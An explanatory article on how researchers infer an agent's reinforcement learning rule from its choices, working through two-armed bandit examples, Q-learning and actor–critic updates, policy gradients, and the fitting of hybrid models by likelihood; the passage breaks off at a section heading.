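# Inferring a reinforcement learning agent's learning mechanism from its behaviour alone

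## What can be seen of a learner and what has to be inferred

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a person, an animal or a computer program) takes actions, receives rewards and changes how it acts as a result. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the idea to describe how people and animals learn by trial and error, and engineers use its algorithms to train machines. An observer can usually record the agent's actions and rewards, but has to infer the process that turned those rewards into later actions, and more than one process could produce the same behaviour. Researchers try to identify the process by writing candidates as equations and testing which best explains the recorded behaviour.

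The usual test bed is the two-armed bandit, which takes its name from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In the version that Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, use for teaching, the agent chooses again and again between two slot machines. One pays a coin with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8. The agent does not know these numbers. Call the poorer machine A and the better one B. The first eight trials might go like this:

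| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | B | B | A | A | B | B | B | B |
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each choice is an action, each coin is a reward, and the situation in which the agent acts is the state. The slot machines offer only one state because the agent faces the same two machines every time. In a maze, each location would be a state, and moving would change the state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Even the policy is something an observer cannot observe directly, since they can see that the agent took B on trial 5 but not whether it had a 50 per cent or a 95 per cent chance of doing so.

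The value of an action is the reward the agent expects from it. In tasks with several steps, this includes later rewards, usually discounted, as Jensen (2023) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*. In the bandit task considered here, a choice leads only to its own payoff, so its value is the same as its expected immediate reward. Fox and Loewenstein (2025) warn in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* that this feature of bandit tasks can mislead people about more complex ones.

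### Three trials by hand

Suppose the agent stores a value Q for each machine and corrects it after every payoff from that machine. The simplest correction is the delta rule, also known as the Rescorla–Wagner rule:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward received, Q is the reward expected, and r − Q is the prediction error. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the prediction error added to the value. The other machine's value does not change.

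The agent also needs a way to get from values to choices. The softmax formula is the common one:

P(B) = exp(βQ_B) / [exp(βQ_A) + exp(βQ_B)]

The parameter β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random regardless of the machines' values, and as β grows it chooses the higher-valued machine more often.

An agent with α = 0.2 and β = 5 starts with both values at zero, so it is equally likely to pick A or B. On trial 1 it picks B and wins. The prediction error is 1 − 0 = 1, so Q_B rises to 0.2, and the softmax gives B a probability of 0.73. On trial 2 the agent picks B again and gets nothing. The prediction error is 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, so Q_B falls by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to 0.16, and the probability of B falls to 0.69. On trial 3 the agent picks A, which had a probability of 0.31, and wins. Q_A rises from 0 to 0.2, which is above Q_B, so the probability of B falls to 0.45.

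Unrolling the delta rule shows that a machine's stored value is a weighted average of its past payoffs. The latest payoff has weight α, the one before it α(1 − α), the one before that α(1 − α)², and so on. The learning rate α therefore sets how fast the influence of past payoffs fades.

An agent could also choose without storing any values. Win-stay-lose-shift, another of the models in Wilson and Collins, repeats a choice that was rewarded and switches after one that was not, apart from a small share of random choices. If 5 per cent of choices are random, the switch to A on trial 3 has a probability of 0.975 under this rule, compared with 0.31 under the delta rule. On trial 8 the agent stays with B after a loss, which has a probability of only 0.025 under win-stay-lose-shift but 0.74 under the delta rule. The product of the probabilities for all eight choices is about 0.013 for the delta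 rule and 0.011 for win-stay-lose-shift. Eight trials are too few to distinguish the two rules, which is one reason experiments use hundreds.

An observer of the first three trials has six facts: B, 1, B, 0, A, 1. The values, prediction errors, α, β and choice probabilities are all part of the observer's hypothesis about the learner. Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026) describe this asymmetry in general terms in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*. Only the agent has access to its internal variables, while the experimenter normally knows the whole task, including payoff probabilities that the agent has to discover. Both have access to the actions. The recorded action may differ from the one the agent settled on, so their models include a separate error process between decision and action.

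Inference from behaviour alone uses the agent's choices, the outcomes that followed them, the description of the task and, in some experiments, response times. Response times help because two processes can favour the same choice but differ in speed. Bera, Fengler and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning*, point out that learning by prediction errors should speed up responses more gradually than recall from working memory does. Behavioural inference does not use neural recordings or an artificial network's weights (its trained connection strengths) or activations (the momentary states of its units). Anyone can read the reasoning that a language model writes out before answering, but Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, cite several studies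 in which such text diverged from the process behind the answer, so it cannot replace examining the model's weights and activations.

### Wanting, scoring and learning

In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people watched reinforcement learning agents on a grid of tiles and commented on the agent's goals, knowledge and decision-making. They made 50 inferences about its decisions and only 18 about its learning mechanism.

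In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer sees an agent's actions but not its rewards, and tries to infer the rewards. The method usually assumes that the agent already acts close to optimally. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) instead study an agent that is still learning. In one version of the problem, they assume only that the agent's average shortfall against the best action shrinks to zero over time. An observer who always guesses that the best action is the one the agent took last will then do about as well as the agent. But the researchers prove that no method is guaranteed to recover the sizes of the rewards from such an agent. The result holds for any learning rule that meets the assumption, so it doesn't identify which rule the agent uses. In the slot-machine task, by contrast, the experimenter set the payoffs, and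 the observer has to infer how the agent uses them.

The separation is imperfect. A coin may be worth more to one participant than to another. The softmax multiplies β by Q, so doubling the worth of every coin affects choices exactly as doubling β does. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) therefore interprets β as sensitivity to reward.

An agent's performance is easier to measure. Possible measures include the number of coins won, the share of choices that went to the better machine, and the regret, which is the expected reward lost by not always choosing the best option. B pays 0.8 of a coin on average and A pays 0.2, so each choice of A adds 0.6 of a coin to the regret. The record above contains two choices of A, so its regret is 1.2 coins.

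A good score is weak evidence of the learning rule that produced it. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, tested three language models, DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5, on a two-armed bandit. When the arms gave rewards with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, the models at their least random output settings took the better arm on 95 to 98 per cent of trials. But when both arms gave rewards with probability 0.25, the same models still chose one arm at least four-fifths of the time in 90 to 97 per cent of runs. Fitting the delta rule and softmax to the choices gave similar estimates in both conditions, with low learning rates (group averages between 0.09 and 0.33) and inverse temperatures almost always at the top of the permitted range. The inverse temperatures need some caution, because an estimate at its upper limit may mean that the fitted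 model lacks an ingredient. The paper itself proposes adding a tendency to repeat past choices.

The remaining unknown is the rule by which experience changes choices, which researchers try to find by fitting learning models. Ostwald and colleagues stress that behavioural researchers judge a candidate rule by how well it explains the recorded choices, regardless of how much reward it would earn. If a participant learns badly, the right model learns badly in the same way. The candidates include rules that keep no value for each action, such as actor–critic learning, and some of these can produce the same choices as the delta rule. Fox and Loewenstein recount the dispute over whether brains store anything like Q.

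### Learning inside an episode

Artificial agents often learn in two ways. Training adjusts the network's weights over a very large number of trials and then stops. The trained agent may keep learning with its weights fixed, by carrying information forward in its activations or in the text it is reading. An episode is one stretch of this experience, and the agent starts each one with no memory of earlier episodes.

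Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, showed how much the two processes can differ. They trained a recurrent network, whose activations feed back into it from one step to the next, on 20,000 episodes of 100 trials. Each episode had two slot machines with new payoff probabilities, and the network received its last action and last reward as inputs. A form of actor–critic learning slowly adjusted the weights. The researchers then set the training algorithm's learning rate to zero and ran 300 new episodes. With its weights fixed, the network still found the better machine. Its regret was lower than that of Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard bandit algorithms, but higher than that of the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. These figures average the best five of 100 training configurations, so a typical network would do less well. Without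 the reward input, performance was at chance.

The frozen network's choices therefore reflect a rule that runs in its activations. That rule can have its own effective learning rate and way of exploring, and an observer cannot identify it just from knowing that engineers used actor–critic training.

Language models raise the same issue. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, gave models a numerical score after each response and put all earlier responses and scores back into the prompt. The responses improved as this record grew. In the bandit experiment of Wang, Ward and Zhang, the prompt similarly lists earlier trips to two planets and the gold found on each, and the model replies with a single letter. A learning rate fitted to those replies describes how the model uses the list, and is a different quantity from the learning rate its developers set in training. The temperature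 setting that controls the randomness of a language model's output is also separate from the inverse temperature in the fitted softmax. When the researchers raised the setting from 0 to 2, the fitted parameter mostly stayed at its upper limit.

### Why the rule is worth knowing

The most obvious reason to identify an agent's learning rule is to predict its choices, since two rules that agree on a past record may predict different choices when the rewards change. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, measured the effect of assuming the wrong rule, using a simulated agent that learns by stored values. A designer has 100 trials, must place exactly 25 rewards on each of two options, and wants to draw as many choices as possible to option 1. A schedule optimised with the correct model drew 64 per cent of the agent's choices to option 1. A common-sense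 schedule that used no learning model, with option 1's rewards early and option 2's late, drew 55 per cent, and a schedule optimised for a different learning model drew 53 per cent. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) reports a later competition with human participants, in which designs based on quantitative models also shaped choices most effectively.

In clinical research, similar learning curves can have different causes. Bera and colleagues compared 87 healthy people with 67 people with schizophrenia on a task in which participants learned the correct response to each of several stimuli. Earlier studies, which fitted choices alone, had attributed the patients' slow learning to limited working memory. When Bera and colleagues fitted response times together with choices, they also found slower learning from prediction errors. The learning rates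 from this joint fit accurately predicted participants' choices in a later test that the fit had not used, while the rates from choices alone predicted too many correct answers. The distinction matters because working memory and learning from prediction errors depend largely on different brain systems.

Researchers often have to infer how an artificial agent learns from its behaviour because they lack access to its internals. Many language models are available only through an interface that returns text, and even when the weights are public, it is hard to work out a learning rule from billions of numbers. Guiomar and colleagues gave people and language models a game with four buttons, one of which showed red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. Players sampled buttons for up to 15 rounds and then named the biased one. People succeeded in about 61 per cent of games, about as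 many as the best language models. Every model was worse than people at choosing which button to sample, but several were as good as people or better at drawing a conclusion from the evidence they had collected.

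## Two learning rules: Q-learning and actor–critic

The agent in the hand-worked slot-machine trials used Q-learning, choosing by comparing stored values. An actor–critic learner has a critic, which stores a single value for the whole situation, and an actor, which stores a response weight for each action. A response weight is a number for how strongly the agent tends towards that action. The agent chooses by comparing these weights and keeps no record of how much reward each action brings.

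Both rules learn from prediction errors, and both store a value of some kind. Hernaus, Gold and colleagues (2018), in *Impaired Expected Value Computations Coupled With Overreliance on Stimulus-Response Learning in Schizophrenia*, distinguish them by what the error updates. Q-learning uses the error to correct the value of the chosen action, while actor–critic learning uses it to correct the value of the situation and to strengthen or weaken the chosen response.

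### The algorithms step by step

Write s for the state, a for the action, r for the reward and δ for the prediction error. A Q-learner applies the delta rule to the value of the action it took:

δ = r − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

An actor–critic learner computes its error from the value of the state, V(s), and uses it twice:

δ = r − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + α_C δ

W(s, a) ← W(s, a) + α_A δ

W(s, a) is the response weight of the chosen action, and α_C and α_A are the learning rates of the critic and the actor. Both learners can choose actions using the softmax formula, with W replacing Q in the actor–critic. Deserno, Boehme and colleagues (2013), in *Reinforcement Learning and Dopamine in Schizophrenia*, set out the same two algorithms and point out that the critic's equations ignore which action the agent took. Colas, Pauli and colleagues treat this action-independent error as the distinguishing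 feature of the actor–critic. The agent's action matters only in the last line, where the agent adjusts only that action's weight.

In tasks with several steps, values include later rewards, so the Q-learner replaces r with r + γ max Q(s′, a′) and the critic replaces it with r + γV(s′). Here s′ is the next state, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. For bandit tasks, the rules with r alone are enough.

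The two rules differ little over the first four trials of the slot-machine record. All learning rates are 0.2, and every learned quantity starts at zero.

| Trial | Choice and reward | Q-learning error | Q_A | Q_B | Critic's error | V | W_A | W_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, 1 | +1 | 0 | 0.20 | +1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | B, 0 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.16 | −0.20 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 3 | A, 1 | +1 | 0.20 | 0.16 | +0.84 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
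| 4 | A, 0 | −0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.33 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The two columns of errors are identical while the agent plays only machine B. They first differ on trial 3, when the agent plays A and wins. The Q-learner has never tried A, so its estimate for A is still 0 and its error is 1. The critic keeps one estimate for both machines, which is already 0.16, so its error is 0.84. On trial 4 the critic's estimate is higher than the Q-learner's, so the missing coin produces a larger negative error and lowers the preference for A more. With an inverse temperature of 5, the Q-learner is now equally likely to choose either machine, while the actor–critic learner chooses B with probability 0.57. Over all eight trials, the recorded choices have a joint probability of about 0.015 under actor–critic and 0.013 under Q-learning, so the record cannot distinguish between these two rules either.

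### What response weights leave out

Deserno and colleagues call the actor's weights "action values", but Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that such weights can't be read as values. They imagine four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A Q-learner that has tried each action often enough stores 1, 2, 3 and 3. An actor–critic learner may settle on always taking the third action or always taking the fourth, since both policies are optimal. If it settles on the third, its weights might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. Even before it has settled, they might be 0, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.2, which gives the fourth action about a fifth of the third's weight even though both yield the same amount of juice.

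This matters little while the agent keeps facing the same four actions, because it gets its three drops either way. But if it could choose only between the first two actions, the Q-learner would take the two drops over the one, while the actor–critic learner, with weights of 0 and 0, would have to guess until it had learned something new. Experiments that try to separate the rules similarly let people learn about options in fixed sets, then offer new combinations in a transfer test. The test gives no feedback, so people have to choose based on what they stored during learning.

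### Gains and losses

The standard example has two pairs of options. Each choice pays 1 or 0 in the gain pair, and 0 or −1 in the loss pair. In both pairs, the better option gives the better outcome 90 per cent of the time, and the worse option gives it 10 per cent of the time. Gold and colleagues used such pairs in an experiment that *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) describes and reanalyses. Participants saw "Win!" for a gain, "Keep your money!" for an avoided loss and "Loss!" for a loss. The experiment also had an 80 per cent version of each pair.

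Suppose the agent has learned to choose the better option in both pairs, and that its values have settled at their long-run averages.

| | Gain pair (1 or 0) | Loss pair (0 or −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value of the better option | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Q-value of the worse option | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Critic's value of the pair | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Critic's error after the better outcome | 1 − 0.9 = +0.1 | 0 − (−0.1) = +0.1 |
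| Critic's error after the worse outcome | 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 | −1 − (−0.1) = −0.9 |

The critic's errors are the same in both pairs. Winning a coin when the critic predicts 0.9 of a coin produces an error of +0.1, and so does losing nothing when it predicts a loss of 0.1. An actor that learns from these errors therefore cannot distinguish an option that often wins from one that often avoids a loss.

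The Q-learner's errors are also +0.1 and −0.9 in both pairs, because its value for the better option is the same 0.9 or −0.1. The two learners differ in how they choose. The Q-learner chooses by the stored level, and 0.9 is far above −0.1. The actor uses its accumulated past errors, which exclude the level because the critic has already subtracted it.

If the choice is now between the frequent winner and the frequent loss-avoider, a Q-learner with an inverse temperature of 5 takes the winner 99 per cent of the time. An actor–critic learner whose critic had settled before the actor learned much should be close to indifferent. The review *Mechanisms Underlying Motivational Dysfunction in Schizophrenia* (2021) says this pairing was of particular interest to the investigators. Another pairing distinguishes the rules more clearly because they predict opposite preferences. Offered the loss-avoider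 (Q-value −0.1) or the worse option of the gain pair (0.1), the Q-learner should take the gain option about 73 per cent of the time at the same inverse temperature. The actor–critic learner should prefer the loss-avoider, because it has learned to choose that option and to reject the other.

The learning phase would not reveal this. Each outcome in the loss pair is an outcome from the gain pair minus 1, so both of the Q-learner's values are lower by 1. The softmax depends only on the difference between them, which is 0.8 in either pair, so the Q-learner's choices stay the same. The critic's value also drops by 1, which leaves its errors unchanged. Both learners should therefore choose the better option about as reliably in one pair as in the other.

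Indifference in the transfer test would count against Q-learning on the raw outcomes but would not prove that the agent is an actor–critic learner. Molinaro and Collins describe a version of Q-learning that first rescales each outcome to the range of outcomes in its own pair, so that the worst counts as 0 and the best as 1. An avoided loss then counts as much as a win, and both better options reach a value of 0.9.

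### Before the critic settles

The table of errors assumes that the critic has already learned the value of each pair, which is not true at the start. If V begins at 0 for both pairs, the first win gives an error of +1 and strengthens the winning response, while the first avoided loss gives an error of 0 and changes nothing. In the loss pair, only an actual loss has an effect at first, by weakening the response that led to it. Once a few losses have pushed V below zero, an avoided loss is better than expected and strengthens the response that produced it. So early on, the response that usually wins gains more weight than the one that usually avoids a loss.

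The gain pair keeps this head start however long training lasts. Each error δ changes V(s) by α_C δ and one of the response weights by α_A δ, so if everything starts at zero, the weights in a pair always add up to V(s) × α_A/α_C. (In the four-trial table the two learning rates are equal, and W_A and W_B do add up to V.) After learning, the weights sum to 0.9 × α_A/α_C in the gain pair and −0.1 × α_A/α_C in the loss pair, a difference of α_A/α_C.

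The frequent winner's share of that lead depends on what the agent chose while the critic was settling. If the agent tried both options in each pair about equally, the winner gets roughly half. With equal learning rates for actor and critic, the winner's weight is then about 0.5 above the loss-avoider's, and at an inverse temperature of 5 the agent chooses the winner about 92 per cent of the time. That is hard to distinguish from the Q-learner's 99 per cent. If the actor learns at a fifth of the critic's rate, the gap in weights is 0.1 and the agent chooses the winner only 62 per cent of the time.

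Indifference is therefore a limiting case, which holds when the critic learns much faster than the actor. People may not learn this way. Hernaus and colleagues fitted a model that combines both learning rules to people with and without schizophrenia, and found average critic learning rates of 0.16 and 0.08, with actor learning rates of about 0.5. Rates from one version of the model do not carry over exactly to another, but experimenters should clearly consider the possibility of a slow critic. A mild preference for the winner is compatible with a pure actor–critic learner, and an experimenter has to simulate the particular model to find out how strong that preference can be.

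### Richer and poorer contexts

The actor–critic also predicts preferences between options with the same chance of reward. Hernaus and colleagues designed a task around this prediction. In one block of trials, participants learned about 90–10 pairs, in which the better option was rewarded 90 per cent of the time and the worse one 10 per cent, together with 75–25 pairs. In another block, they learned about 75–25 pairs together with 60–40 pairs. The 75 per cent options were equally good in both blocks, but participants learned about them alongside 90 per cent options in one block and 60 per cent options in the other.

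Suppose the critic keeps one value for each block, and the agent has learned to choose the better option in each pair. The rich block is then worth (0.90 + 0.75)/2 = 0.825 per trial, and the poor block (0.75 + 0.60)/2 = 0.675. The average error for the 75 per cent option is 0.75 − 0.825 = −0.075 in the rich block and 0.75 − 0.675 = +0.075 in the poor one, so its response weight drifts down in the rich block and up in the poor one. In a transfer test, the agent should prefer the 75 per cent option from the poor block. A Q-learner stores 0.75 for both and should have no preference.

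Early learning does not help to separate the rules in this case either, but for a different reason. An agent that chooses at random is rewarded half the time on every pair, since 90% and 10% average to 50%, as do 60% and 40%. The blocks differ in richness only once the agent has learned to pick the better options, so the preference takes time to build up. The preference also requires a critic that learns, because if α_C were close to zero, V would stay near zero in both blocks and equal rewards would give equal errors. Hernaus and colleagues checked this by simulation. They removed Q-learning and random noise from the models they had fitted to patients, and found that higher critic learning rates went with a larger simulated preference for the poorer block's option (a rank correlation of about 0.4).

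The predicted preference depends on what counts as one situation for the critic. If the critic kept a separate value for each pair, as in the gain and loss example, its value for every 75–25 pair would be 0.75 regardless of the block, and the predicted preference would disappear. The term "actor–critic" doesn't specify this, so a modeller has to decide it before deriving the prediction.

### Learning a policy by its gradient

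The actor–critic belongs to a larger family of methods that adjust a policy directly. They work like someone climbing a hill in fog, who feels which way the ground rises and takes a small step in that direction. Here the height of the ground is the reward that the agent can expect, and each position is a possible policy. The policy-gradient theorem gives the slope:

∇_θ J(π_θ) = E[ Q^π(s, a) ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) ]

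- θ stands for the numbers that define the policy, such as the response weights, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s.
- J(π_θ) is the total reward that the agent can expect if it follows this policy, with later rewards discounted by γ for each step.
- ∇_θ J(π_θ) is the gradient, which says how fast J would change with a small change in each of the numbers in θ.
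- Q^π(s, a) is the total discounted reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the current policy from then on.
- ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) is the direction in which to change θ so as to make action a more probable.
- E is the average over the states and actions that the agent meets while it follows the policy.

The agent should increase each action's probability in proportion to its value. Q^π is the value under the agent's current policy, whereas standard Q-learning tries to estimate values under the best policy. In a bandit task, these values are the same.

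For two slot machines and a softmax with an inverse temperature of 1, the formula adds αr(1 − P) to the weight of the chosen machine and subtracts the same amount from the weight of the other, where P is the probability of the choice and r is the amount it paid. On the first trial of the record, the agent chose B, which had a probability of 0.5 and paid 1, so with α = 0.2 the weight of B rises by 0.1 and the weight of A falls by 0.1.

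The agent can also subtract a baseline from r, which leaves the average step unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the action. With V(s) as the baseline, r − V(s) is the critic's prediction error, and the agent becomes an actor–critic that adjusts both weights at once. This version behaves differently in the gain and loss example. If the agent currently takes the better option with probability P, the average change in that option's weight is αP(1 − P) times the difference between the two options' average payoffs. V cancels out, and the difference is 0.8 in both pairs, so the frequent winner gains no early advantage on average, even while the critic is still settling. Two models called actor–critic can therefore make different predictions about how strongly an agent should prefer the winner, because only one of them weakens the unchosen response.

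### The dispute over "value-free" learning

Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021), in *Value-free reinforcement learning*, argue that policy-gradient models give a simpler account than value-based models of how people and animals learn from reward. A value-based learner estimates what each action is worth and uses those estimates to choose, while a policy-gradient learner improves its choices directly. They review behavioural and neural findings that they think policy-gradient models explain more simply.

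Hayden and Niv argue more broadly that putting everything on a single scale of worth is hard and often unnecessary, since people can tell whether an orange or a car would relieve thirst without working out the exact value of either. They also cite experiments in which people appeared to learn which of two options was better without learning what either was worth. Policies are relative, because the probabilities of all the options must add up to one, and they point out that this could explain why adding a third option can change people's preference between two others. This evidence is less decisive because, as they acknowledge, models with values can explain the same effect if the values adapt to the range of options on offer.

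Fox and Loewenstein object that policy-gradient methods are not free of value at all. Their argument starts from the theorem, which has Q^π in it. To know how far to raise the probability of an action, the agent needs some estimate of how successful the action was, and that is its value. REINFORCE, one of the basic policy-gradient methods, uses the rewards that actually followed:

∇_θ J(π_θ) ≈ Σ_t R_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

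R_t is the return, the discounted sum of all rewards from step t onwards in one run of experience. It is a single noisy sample of Q^π(s_t, a_t).

Fox and Loewenstein think bandit tasks mislead here, because in them R_t is just the coin that the machine paid, and the agent seems never to need a value. In a two-step task, an agent might be able to turn left for one coin, which ends the episode, or turn right for nothing and find five coins in the next room. If it strengthened actions by their immediate reward, it would strengthen only the left turn. REINFORCE with γ = 0.9 credits the right turn with 4.5 coins, which requires the agent to carry information about the later reward back to the earlier choice.

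They do accept that the two methods differ in what the agent stores. They call the values in REINFORCE "volatile" because the agent computes them to learn, then discards them, and does not consult them when it chooses. Conversely, they add, a Q-learner stores its values but computes its choice probabilities afresh from them. On this view, both methods alternate between evaluating a policy and improving it, but they differ in which step's result they store. The actor–critic in the earlier examples stores both a policy and values, though its values are for situations, not actions.

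The two sides partly mean different things by "value". Hayden and Niv say they mean the worth of a single item or event on a common scale, not the expected sum of future rewards. In the two-step example, they would ask whether the brain has a scale on which it can compare five coins with, say, a drink. Fox and Loewenstein are concerned with the 4.5. Their reply is therefore a stronger objection to the label "value-free" than to Hayden and Niv's doubts about a common scale. It still gives some reason to question those doubts, because an agent that adds up future rewards of different kinds seems to need a common unit. Hayden and Niv concede that reinforcement learning models assume such a unit, but deny that the resulting values must be as consistent as economists assume.

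The remaining claim is that policy learning is simpler. Behavioural researchers usually measure a model's complexity by its number of fitted parameters. Fox and Loewenstein agree that a policy-gradient model may need fewer of them, since it has no separate step from values to choices. But they argue that the demands on the learner should count as well. REINFORCE has to store a whole sequence of states, actions and rewards until the return is known, whereas a value-based learner can update after every step and then discard the data. However, value-based learning requires stronger assumptions about the environment, while some policy-gradient methods still work when the agent can judge only how well a whole sequence went. In a bandit task the sequence is one trial long, so REINFORCE needs no extra memory and the objection is weak. The objection does apply to claims about how animals and people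 learn in general, which researchers have often based on bandit data.

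## Fitting a mixture of learning rules to choices

An agent may combine Q-learning with actor–critic learning. Hernaus and colleagues, and Molinaro and Collins, fit a hybrid model in which the two rules learn side by side from the same experience and a mixing weight sets how much each contributes to choice. Fitting such a model means finding the parameter values that make the recorded choices most probable.

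### From a record to a likelihood

Starting from a guess at the parameters, the researcher goes through five steps:

1. Run each rule on the record. Both rules update after every trial from the choice the agent actually made and the reward it actually got, even on trials where the rule favoured the other option.
2. Combine the outputs of the two rules with the mixing weight.
3. Turn the result into choice probabilities with the softmax.
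4. On each trial, take the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the agent's actual choice, and add up these logarithms.
5. Change the parameters and repeat, looking for the values that give the highest sum.

The likelihood is the probability of the whole record under the model, and the sum in step 4 is its logarithm, the log-likelihood. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, but it avoids producing numbers too small for a computer to store. A thousand choices with a probability of 0.5 each have a joint probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, close to the smallest positive number that ordinary computer arithmetic can hold.

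Molinaro and Collins do the combining in step 2 with this formula:

H(a) = hQ(a) + (1 − h)W(a)

Here h is the mixing weight, so h = 1 is pure Q-learning and h = 0 is pure actor–critic learning. The softmax uses H in place of Q. The table applies the formula to the first four trials of the slot-machine record, with the values worked out earlier (learning rates of 0.2 and an inverse temperature of 5). The second and third columns give machine B's lead over machine A just before each choice.

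| Trial and choice | Q_B − Q_A | W_B − W_A | Probability of the choice, h = 0.2 | Probability of the choice, h = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, B | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2, B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 3, A | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.310 | 0.310 |
| 4, A | −0.04 | −0.008 | 0.518 | 0.534 |
| Log-likelihood | | | −2.835 | −2.805 |

The likelihood of the record is 0.0587 with a mixing weight of 0.2 and about 3 per cent higher, 0.0605, with a weight of 0.6. The difference comes entirely from trial 4, because the two rules produce identical numbers until then. A record provides information about the mixing weight only on trials where the rules' predictions differ.

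On these four trials the likelihood increases with h, so the best estimate is h = 1, pure Q-learning. Fitting all eight trials, with the other parameters unchanged, moves the estimate to the other end of its range, h = 0, which is pure actor–critic learning. A longer record helps most if it includes trials on which the two rules favour different options, such as a choice between an option that often avoids a loss and the worse option of a gain pair.

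Models often also include a small share ε of purely random choices to allow for slips. Without it, one slip can dominate the fit. In a model with three actions and an inverse temperature of 25, an action whose stored strength is 0 has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹ when another action's strength is 1, and choosing it once lowers the log-likelihood by 25. If 5 per cent of choices are random, the same slip lowers it by about 4.

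### Mixing before or after the softmax

The hybrid above mixes stored quantities and then applies the softmax once. A modeller can also let each rule produce a complete policy and mix the two policies:

π(a) = ρπ₁(a) + (1 − ρ)π₂(a)

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning*, uses this form to combine working memory with a slower learning process. Collins reasons that the two processes do not track comparable quantities, whereas models that mix before the softmax usually assume that both estimate the same thing, such as expected reward. The Q-learning and actor–critic hybrid fits that assumption poorly, since a response weight is not an estimate of reward.

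Both formulas contain a number between 0 and 1 called a mixing weight, but the two weights are not interchangeable. The next table compares the formulas on two trials with options X and Y, an inverse temperature of 5 and a weight of 0.6 on Q-learning.

| | Trial where the rules disagree | Trial where they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of X in Q-values | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Lead of X in response weights | −0.8 | +0.1 |
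| Probability of X, mixing stored quantities | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| Probability of X, mixing policies | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Policy weight that would match the stored-quantity mixture | 0.35 | 0.86 |

On the trial where the rules disagree, the actor–critic has the stronger preference. If the mixture combines the rules' stored quantities, which are unbounded, a strong preference can outweigh a weak one even with the smaller weight, so the agent mostly picks Y. A policy mixture combines probabilities, which are limited to between 0 and 1. Q-learning alone would choose X with probability 0.73, so its weight of 0.6 keeps the mixture's probability of X at 0.44 or more, however strong the actor–critic's preference for Y. The last row shows that there is no fixed conversion between the two kinds of weight, since matching a stored-quantity weight of 0.6 would require a policy-mixture weight of 0.35 on one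 trial and 0.86 on the other.

Mixing weights from two models that both mix before the softmax may not be comparable either. Response weights have no natural unit, because doubling the actor's learning rate doubles all of them, and changing the mixing weight can partly compensate (the next section covers such trade-offs). Molinaro and Collins fix the scale by dividing the actor's response weights, after each update, by the sum of their absolute values. Suppose B has a response weight of 0.2 after one win and A has 0. Dividing by the sum turns these into 1 and 0. With h = 0.6, this raises the probability of choosing B on trial 2 of the slot-machine record from 0.73 to 0.93, although the learning rates, inverse temperature and mixing weight have stayed the same.

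### What a mixing weight of 0.6 means

In the stored-quantity hybrid, h = 0.6 means that the agent's choices look as if it had multiplied its Q-values by 0.6 and the actor–critic's response weights by 0.4, then added them. Q-learning's influence also depends on how much each set of values differs between actions. If the response weights differ by much more than the Q-values do, the actor–critic can determine most choices even at h = 0.6.

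For a policy mixture, a mixture weight of 0.6 could mean that the agent used Q-learning on 60 per cent of trials. An agent that tossed a biased coin before each choice to decide which rule to follow would have exactly the mixed probabilities. So would an agent that blended the two policies on every trial, and we cannot tell the two agents apart from their choices. For a stored-quantity mixture, the weight is not the share of trials on which the agent used Q-learning, as the table shows.

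A model with a constant weight may give an intermediate estimate for an agent that used one rule early and the other late, so some models let the weight vary over time. Similarly, a group average of 0.6 could come from participants who all mix the rules, or from a group in which 60 per cent are pure Q-learners and the rest are pure actor–critic learners. Plotting the individual estimates would help distinguish these cases if the estimates are precise enough.

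An estimated mixing weight between 0 and 1 does not prove that both rules are at work. The estimate cannot go above 1, so random error in fitting a pure Q-learner can only push it down, and the average estimate across a group of pure Q-learners will be below 1. To claim a mixture, the researcher has to show that the hybrid fits the choices better than each pure rule does, by enough to justify its extra parameters.

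### Searching for the best parameters

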